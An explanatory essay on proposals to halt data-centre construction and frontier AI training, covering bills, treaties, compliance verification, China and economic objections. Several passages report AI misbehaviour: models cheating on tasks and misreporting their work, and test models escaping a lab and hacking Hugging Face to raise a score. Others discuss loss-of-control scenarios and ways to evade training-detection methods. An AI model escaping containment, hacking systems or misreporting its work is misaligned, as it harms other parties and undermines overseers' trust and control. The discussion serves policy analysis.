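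The bill would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade data centres, so work on half-finished sites would have to stop. It has no exemption for projects that already hold permits. It does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably be illegal. Companies could still use their existing hardware to train and release models.

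The halt has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws that meet all of these requirements:

| Subject | What the laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' health, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity |
| Workers | Policies prevent job displacement by AI, and the public shares in the companies' wealth |
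| Bills and environment | New or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject each project |
| Subsidies and labour | Data centres receive no government subsidy and create union jobs with strong labour standards |

One of those laws would also have to state expressly that it ends the moratorium. Read literally, some of the requirements are so demanding that Congress might never meet them. No government knows how to prevent all job displacement from a general-purpose technology, and almost any large building does some harm to the environment. In practice the list is a starting point for negotiation, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the requirements.

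The bill would still change the bargaining position in Washington, much as a local moratorium does in a town. Companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing. Under the bill, they couldn't build until Congress acted, so the industry would need the legislation it now has reason to resist.

During the halt, the energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and agreements with governments. The secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. This part of the bill addresses the secrecy that local campaigners complain about, and Congress could pass it without stopping any construction.

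The bill also forbids exports to any country without comparable laws of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI training and deployment elsewhere. Probably no country has laws that meet the whole list, so the ban would at first apply to American allies as well as rivals. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build a destructive AI. The ban would also make it harder for American companies to move their projects abroad, but it would not stop a country from using chips it makes itself.

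State moratorium bills mostly concern the effects of the buildings, and WIRED describes the federal bill's addition of AI safety as a significant departure from them. Only one of the 16 findings at the start of the federal bill, on Meta's campus in Louisiana, concerns a data centre's use of resources. The others are mostly warnings from executives and scientists about jobs, surveillance and extinction, or calls for regulation and a pause, including the 2023 open letter. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders likewise cites electric bills, lost jobs, deepfakes and human extinction together as reasons for the moratorium.

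This combination allows residents worried about electricity costs and researchers worried about human extinction to support the same bill. It also makes the halt harder to end, because solving one group's problem does not satisfy the other.

### Three aims and a willing town

Supporters of a halt want at least three different things. Some want better terms. Adelson can imagine data centres that benefit their host communities, but wants time to settle subsidies, utility rates and how sites are chosen. In Merrillville, Indiana, the council president told Fortune (2026) that the town would use its one-year moratorium to learn from a project next door before deciding what was appropriate.

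Some campaigners want fewer data centres. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch says the question is "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. Others want to slow AI. Sanders's office says his bill would slow AI development so that democracy can catch up. Debora Juarez, a Seattle councilmember, said her city's one-year moratorium was its position on AI as well as data centres, and that she would halt both entirely if she could, according to The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026).

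Suppose a developer offers to build a town a data centre that supplies its own clean power and uses recycled water. The developer takes no tax breaks, publishes the meter readings and signs a contract with penalties that the town can enforce. Residents approve the deal in an open vote.

Someone who wanted better terms now has them, and so has no reason to stop the project. The argument from consent also supports letting it proceed, since a national moratorium would overrule the residents' vote. AI Now could reply that neighbouring towns share the grid and did not vote. That is a good reason for regional rules on costs, but a weak one for blocking a project that already pays those costs.

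The case for fewer data centres is much weaker here, but two objections remain. The clean electricity might have replaced a gas plant elsewhere, and the project still adds to the power of a few large companies. Whether those objections justify a halt depends on how useful the computing is, and the town has no good way to judge that.

Reducing a data centre's noise and pollution does not address the aim of slowing AI, because the centre can still train the same models. But a town that refuses a data centre to slow AI gives up real benefits and has almost no effect on AI if the developer builds the same campus elsewhere. Slowing AI can justify a halt only if the halt covers an area large enough to limit the total supply of computing power, and only if the danger from faster AI outweighs what people lose by waiting.

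## The case for pausing frontier AI

People who fear the models themselves want governments to impose a halt on every developer. They argue that AI systems may soon exceed human abilities, that developers cannot reliably control such systems, and that competition keeps any one company from waiting until it can. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly endorsed much of this argument without calling for a halt.

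### How soon AI could exceed human abilities

In July 2026, those employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did this research, each generation could speed up work on the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the first signatories. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

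The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. It cites independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. By July 2026, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had written that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of automated AI research, was plausible within two years.

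An obvious objection is that AI companies benefit from the belief that their products will soon become enormously powerful. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the charge of hype by conceding that it might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. That reply is fair as far as it goes, since the case for a pause requires only a serious chance of such systems, not a firm date.

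The value of a pause still depends on when it starts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Wolfe's remark in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a collection of reactions to the letter. Another person he quotes thinks a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing, but that six more months now might decide the outcome, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. If that is right, a pause that starts too early wastes time that researchers could use better later.

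### Unreliable control

Nobody can tell from the numbers inside a trained model how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and models cheat on tasks and give users false accounts of their work.

The most striking evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI, according to KQ2, disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. The company was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the models broke in to raise a score on an internal test. By August, the campaign group WeMove Europe had counted three such incidents within a few weeks, the latest involving a Meta model, in its petition *AI should serve us, not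 tech billionaires!* (2026).

A more capable system with the same tendency to cheat could do more damage and might be harder to catch, although a sceptic can answer that cheating on a test is a long way from seizing power, and that the companies noticed and disclosed it. One signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Supporters of a halt also cite expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and in 2025 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10–25%. These figures record how worried informed people are, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of the risk.

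A more practical objection is that AI could do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making systems pursue the goals people intend. MIRI's team replies that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, while systems capable of solving it may be too dangerous to trust. The two sides disagree about whether AI will, for a time, be good enough to help and still weak enough to control. If there is such a period, a pause of months or a few years at that point makes more sense than the halt MIRI wants, which could last decades.

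### Why companies do not stop by themselves

The 2023 open letter had no effect on the industry's pace, as The Decoder notes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals, who build the dangerous system anyway. According to the employees' letter, countries face the same pressure.

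Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." He is partly right, since OpenAI did halt some of its work for short periods in 2026, but a company can stop for two weeks much more easily than for two years. Other critics suspect the large companies of wanting rules that keep out smaller competitors, a motive that would be hard to prove or rule out. Most staff did not sign the letter. On the day of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that used LinkedIn figures for the workforce. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

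The companies could in theory escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this difficult. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better models would limit what customers can buy, much as a production quota does. Good intentions are a poor defence, as engineers found in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) when they argued that they had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and told industries that want an exemption from competition to ask Congress.

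The German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung reported in *PauseAI* that the heads of large AI companies warned of superintelligence over the weekend of 12–13 September 2026. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

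The subscribers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and similar public statements alone are not enough. Courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Writing to the government is therefore much safer for companies than privately agreeing on when to stop training. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case may discourage companies from talking to each other.

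Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. The two positions are compatible, because companies can publish safety research and tighten their own tests without a waiver, but a shared timetable for a halt probably needs one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. A law ordering every company to stop would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with their rivals.

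### From danger to a compulsory halt

The danger alone does not justify a halt, because governments could respond with safety tests, licences or liability. MIRI's team argues for a halt by comparing AI with other hazards. Nuclear regulators take strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill far fewer people. By that standard, nobody should build superintelligence until the chance of extinction is much lower.

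The comparison is strong if the 10% is roughly right and a halt would remove most of it, but neither is certain. MIRI itself expects a halt to sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian government. It thinks the alternative is worse, because without a halt perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever built.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why waiting for clearer signs of danger could fail. A developer needs far more chips to train a frontier model than the few needed to run it. The finished model is a file that fits on a portable drive, at about a terabyte for the largest openly available ones. Once the file exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A halt would therefore have to come before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody knows in advance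 which model that will be.

Uncertainty about where the danger threshold lies is a reason to stop early, but it would have been a reason to stop at almost any point in the past few years. Developers have trained many models stronger than GPT-4 since 2023 without a catastrophe. That record does not make the next model safe, but it does mean that justifying a particular date for a pause requires some evidence that the threshold is near.

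*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a middle course, a treaty under which developers could train large models subject to audits, and a network of government safety institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. Most pause proposals would instead stop development until someone showed that it was safe.

### What the proposals would stop

The main texts differ widely in what they would halt and for how long. Some set limits in FLOP, the total number of basic arithmetic operations a training run uses.

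| Text | What it would stop | Who decides | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The laboratories, or governments if they do not act quickly | Time: at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
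| PauseAI's proposal, version of October 2024 | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4, including any run above 10²⁵ FLOP | A new international agency under a UN-wide treaty | A guarantee of safety, with strong democratic control |
| MIRI's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A council that starts with the US and China | Possibly a years-long record of success in alignment, expert consensus and controls on misuse |
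| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | The US government, as part of an international effort to develop the tools | No halt to end |
| WeMove Europe's petition, August 2026 | Development of dangerous AI and of the most powerful systems | EU institutions and member states, then a global committee | Proof of safety to independent evaluators, or the drafting of a global treaty |

The 2023 letter is the only one with a fixed minimum period, six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) quotes the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if laboratories did not pause quickly. The institute hoped that companies would use the time to agree on safer ways to proceed, but admitted that the new rules and institutions it wanted would take longer than six months. Even if everyone had complied, the pause could have ended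 with most of that work unfinished.

The 2025 statement replaces a time limit with conditions. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, a single sentence. It leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents, and when a project to build a better chatbot becomes a project to build superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

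Several proposals are licensing schemes on paper but in effect a halt, because they require a guarantee of safety that no developer can now give. PauseAI would let developers train systems beyond GPT-4 if they could guarantee safety, and WeMove Europe would let them proceed once they had proved to evaluators that their systems were safe. PauseAI accepts that the halt should be permanent if the alignment problem proves unsolvable. The standard of proof therefore matters more than whether campaigners call the measure a pause, a ban or a licence.

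The text of PauseAI's proposal is dated because companies already sell many models stronger than GPT-4, so it would hold new training below the level of products in daily use. In their 2026 post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the demand more loosely, as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They argue that a movement needs one clear demand, even if policy experts would prefer a range of options.

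WeMove Europe's petition, which it ran with PauseAI, gives two different conditions for ending a pause. In the opening, the pause lasts until companies prove their systems safe, but in the last demand it lasts only until a global treaty is drafted. A treaty could be drafted long before the systems are proved safe.

The employees ask only for the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" AI development if that becomes necessary. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft and wanted an explicit option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want the means to slow AI development, but poor evidence that they want to slow it now.

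### How governments could check compliance

Rival governments would not take each other's word that they had paused. Most plans for verifying a pause rely on frontier training needing thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Much of the research comes from groups that favour a pause, but they openly acknowledge the gaps.

Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the essential lithography machines. With so few suppliers, new chips are fairly easy to follow into registered data centres. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten,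 2026) suggests that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip but not which building it is in, and governments may refuse to open military sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how new chips could report their own location. Servers at known places would time a chip's replies to calculate the farthest away it could be. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies, so the method needs better chip security than exists now.

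Satellite images can be searched for large, undeclared data centres. The table gives sizes in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The visible signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times are rough estimates that assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

| Hidden site | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
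|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers far too big for the building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Satellite images reliably reveal sites above 10 MW if their owners don't try to hide them. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, the software missed every sampled site below that size. Electricity records have similar limits, because a 0.1 MW load looks like that of millions of ordinary businesses. If the owner deliberately hid it, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice.

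Lower limits on training compute are harder to enforce. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which a hidden 10 MW site would need years to reach. The same site could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. MIRI's draft therefore requires any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored building, since 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the limit. Satellites cannot find groups of chips that small, so enforcement would depend on chip records, informants and intelligence agencies.

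Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. The chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that finds this rhythm with a simple power meter. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

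The researchers also tested eight ways to disguise training, and only one worked: varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing power needed to produce an equally good model to 1.9 to 3.7 times the normal amount. The result is encouraging, but the power data were simulated, and the method helps only at sites where inspectors have installed a meter.

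Inspectors could also rerun samples of an operator's declared work to see whether the results match, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets. Another option is to restrict the data links between groups of chips, so that a group of 128, for example, could be used to answer users' questions but not to join a larger training run. This would address one of the main loopholes, splitting a large run among many small sites. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of development. Human inspectors with full access could replace many of these methods sooner, if governments let the inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, although missiles are easier to count than copies of an AI model.

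### Better algorithms on frozen hardware

A fixed limit on computing power would hold back AI less over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett collected estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If progress continued at the low end, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after about two years, match one that needs ten times as much computing today. After a little over six years, it would match one that needs a thousand times as much. At the high end, those periods would be about seven months and 20 months.

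A single discovery can also cause a jump in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but each reduction would make violations possible at smaller sites, and the table above shows how quickly sites become invisible as they shrink. Eventually people might train dangerous models on home computers, and researchers at MIRI think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

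They conclude that a lasting halt must also restrict research, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also proposes that inspectors review training code at monitored sites and look for unfamiliar methods. A laboratory that had secretly developed a better algorithm on a small cluster would then risk exposure when it used the algorithm at scale.

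PauseAI would consider limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving chips. In the United States, a law against publishing algorithms would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Research restrictions that rely on monitoring human researchers would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, which is one reason MIRI wants the halt to happen before then.

The objection is serious, but historical rates of algorithmic progress may overstate it. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and the past estimates come from years when laboratories' supply of chips was growing fast. A freeze on large training runs would probably slow the discovery of better algorithms too, though nobody knows by how much. A limit on computing power alone could plausibly delay progress by a few years. A delay of decades would also require the research restrictions,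 and a much more intrusive system to enforce them.

### What happens when a pause ends

A related fear is that AI abilities would jump suddenly when a pause ended. If governments stopped large training runs for two years, factories would still make chips and researchers would still improve algorithms. At the low estimate, algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the first run after the pause would get nine times as much from each chip, and developers would have far more chips. That run might produce a model several stages ahead of the last one, and people would have had no chance to find the faults in the models that companies would otherwise have released in between.

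How bad the jump would be depends on the design of the pause. A six-month pause would lead to only a small jump. A long pause that restricted research and capped chip production, as some treaty proposals would, would also limit it. Governments could raise the training limit in steps when the pause ended and require tests at each step. None of the short public texts includes such a plan, and neither the 2023 letter nor WeMove Europe's petition explains how development should restart.

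A country might also leave the treaty without warning and start training on chips it already has, which would be harder to handle than an orderly end. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this "breakout" could leave others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the AI services they use now. MIRI's draft keeps the chips running under inspection and relies on sanctions to deter breakout, with other means of disruption as a last resort.

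## The case for building on and the case for conditions

Opponents of a halt disagree about how much the campaigners get right. The Trump administration rejects both moratoria and AI pauses, and argues that the country has far more to lose by waiting than by building. Many governors, policy researchers and engineers accept that data centres can harm people nearby, but would let construction continue under binding conditions.

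### Growth and the cost of delay

On 31 August 2026 President Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor", and promised those that accept them lower taxes and plenty of jobs (ABC News, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026). Earlier that month he had said that data centres could be "bigger than oil" and called the Texas pause a mistake. Three days after defeat in the midterms, he was still praising AI's "riches" (Porter, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*, 2026). On frontier AI, he dismissed warnings of extinction in September and promised to speed up (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026).

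Building data centres adds to growth while construction lasts, but the larger gain should come from what people do with AI afterwards. If that use adds one percentage point to annual growth, a year's delay would leave output about 1% lower in every later year than it would otherwise be, or some $300 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. Nobody knows the true figure, but even a much smaller one would make a long national halt expensive.

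The medical argument against delay is that AI could save lives. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year worldwide. If AI led to treatments that prevented one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 100,000 more deaths. Politicians may give these deaths too little weight because nobody could name the victims, while the neighbours of a noisy campus can come to a council meeting.

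Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is one good precedent for such gains. It predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a specialised system that used little computing power by frontier standards, and a pause on general-purpose models could exempt others like it. That exemption would protect less of the benefit as general models take on more scientific work.

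In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a society that grows richer by using AI but runs a small risk of extinction each year it does so, and chooses when to stop. If extra income keeps much of its value as people grow rich, they accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If its value falls faster, they accept only a small chance. But if AI also lengthens lives, even cautious people will run large risks, because the benefit, like the danger, is then measured in years of life.

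Jones's result suggests that the medical argument is stronger than the growth argument. The result applies less well to a short pause, because the society in his model stops for good and gives up all later gains, while a one-year pause only postpones them. Under the decades-long halt that some MIRI researchers contemplate, most people now alive could miss the benefits altogether, so the halt would have to avert a very large danger to be justified.

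The economic harm from a halt also depends on whether it delays construction overall. Some opponents say both that moratoria destroy growth and that developers build elsewhere. If the same campus opens in the next county a few months later, the town loses a project but the country loses little.

The industry argues that ordinary life depends on data centres. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, the main American trade association, said that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. In its *DCC Statement on White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the coalition calls data centres "not optional infrastructure" and mentions telehealth appointments first among their uses.

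Existing sites would keep running under a moratorium, so no service would be switched off. Later, as demand outgrew capacity, cloud companies would raise prices or limit use, and a hospital might have to bid against an AI laboratory for the same servers. The federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would prevent some of this by exempting most ordinary cloud sites.

### Would China take the lead?

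Trump also wrote in his post that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres. A halt would give China the lead only if Chinese laboratories were close behind, had enough computing power to continue, and chose to continue while American laboratories paused.

Chinese AI companies are close to their American rivals. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in one test of front-end coding. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Other assessments of the model were less favourable. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' testing institutes found it significantly worse than the best models at hacking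 tasks. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that it probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

Several people have tried to measure the gap in months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives the American institute's figure for another Chinese model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, and the best open models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it.

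| Model | Date (2026) | Measure | Distance behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | US government's combined capability tests | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
| Kimi K3 | July | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| Kimi K3 | On release of its weights | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Open models in general | September | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
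| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

The estimates differ largely because they use different measures, but the gap is also narrowing on a single measure. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The British institute had also shortened its estimate for open models, from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. These comparisons use publicly available models. American laboratories may have reached the same scores in private earlier, so their real lead is probably longer.

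Even with a lag of only three months, Chinese laboratories might need longer than that to take the lead after an American halt. They learn from published American work, and some train their models on the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks that Kimi K3 is partly a product of distillation. If American models stopped improving, Chinese laboratories would have to find the next steps themselves, which is slower. Even so, a year-long pause by American laboratories alone would probably eliminate their lead.

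China's main handicap in AI is a shortage of computing power. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese factories struggle to make equivalents in quantity because ASML cannot sell its most advanced lithography machines there. Some Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, but that access depends on American policy. Engineering Inc. counts about twelve times as many data centres in the United States as in China, although the number of buildings is a poor guide to computing power.

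America's weak point is electricity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the country lacks the power generation to develop AI further, according to PBS's *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*. China has plenty of new power stations but too few chips. A national moratorium would therefore add to the shortage that already holds American companies back. Trump may add to it too, since he said in late November that he wanted to stop American companies from building AI data centres abroad, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. If he succeeds, a company that American towns turn away will have fewer places to build.

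How much a halt would help China depends on the kind of halt. A town's moratorium barely affects total American capacity. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop work even on half-built sites, so American capacity would stop growing within months. But the bill would also keep American chips away from China. A pause on frontier training would give Chinese laboratories an immediate opportunity, unless they paused as well.

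### What Beijing says about the risk

Chinese officials now treat loss of control over AI as a real danger. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". China's internet regulator has included the danger in its safety framework since 2024, and the 2025 version describes an AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, copies itself and seeks power. Rules are stronger evidence of concern than speeches, and the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines from May that require developers of AI agents, systems that act on their own, to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour.

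*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) made an argument that an American campaigner for a pause could have made: frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and an "intelligence explosion" could produce goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

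*Qiushi* recommends safety rules for AI development instead of a pause. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026) ruled out refusing to develop AI and blamed the accident on America's neglect of safety. In late November, *Working Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, recommended safety limits that nobody may cross, along with room for companies to experiment. It proposes that countries begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health, and build trust from there. Qing Yuan says American export controls have damaged that trust.

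Beijing also suspects the motives of Americans who want to slow AI down. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans debate, and said their makers might have to speed up to experience them. China's minister of state security has warned that American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure, which gives Beijing reason both to catch up and to want American laboratories to stop.

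### Replies from those who want a mutual pause

Most serious proposals for a long pause would not have America stop alone. MIRI's draft treaty begins with the United States and China, and neither would have to halt unless the other did. The objection that China would take the lead then becomes a doubt about whether China would sign and whether each side could catch the other cheating.

Supporters of a mutual pause also question whether winning the race would benefit the winner. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, interviewed on the podcast Clearer Thinking, doubts that it makes sense to speak of controlling a superintelligence. If nobody can control it, getting there first is no advantage, and America would gain from stopping regardless of what China did. Whether AI can be controlled is the deepest disagreement in the China debate. People who expect AI to remain a tool will want their own country to have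 the best one, while those who expect it to escape human control will not much care who built it.

Some of these doubts come from the right. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation compares the race to the "domino theory", the belief that took the United States into Vietnam. It argues that Americans are wrong to assume either that superintelligence would be easy to control or that China wants it. Chinese investment in AI does not prove that China wants superintelligence, since a government can want better factories and weapons without wanting a machine that outthinks it.

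Thorbecke, a columnist who dislikes much of the apocalyptic talk about AI, argues that Washington can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing, because China already regulates AI heavily. This is a good argument against people who oppose all regulation, but a weaker one against people who oppose a pause, because China's rules do not stop its laboratories from training larger models.

A treaty looks unlikely for now. Trump and Xi have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it is useful only after something has gone wrong, and Thorbecke recalls that China refused a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon affair. Trump also wants to develop AI faster. A more modest course is to prepare for a pause without starting one. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, recommends spending money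 now to keep America's options open, because nobody knows which strategy will turn out best. Better inspection methods would fit that advice and would not reduce America's lead.

### Rules in place of a halt

People who prefer conditions think a halt is a poor match for the complaints. Omaar (2026) argues in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* that a construction ban does not follow from any of the concerns about extinction, household costs or jobs cited in the bill. The engineering firms' association that publishes *Engineering Inc.* proposes a separate remedy for each complaint: new supply and better-designed rates for electricity, different cooling and reuse for water, and zoning, setbacks and noise limits for land.

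Turner Lee and West, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, are less hostile to moratoria than their article's title suggests. They think a pause can give a community time to collect data, hold public meetings and negotiate with the developer. Without that work, they expect the anger to return when the pause ends. They also point out that slowing construction does not reduce demand for computing, so the places that accept data centres need protection in any case.

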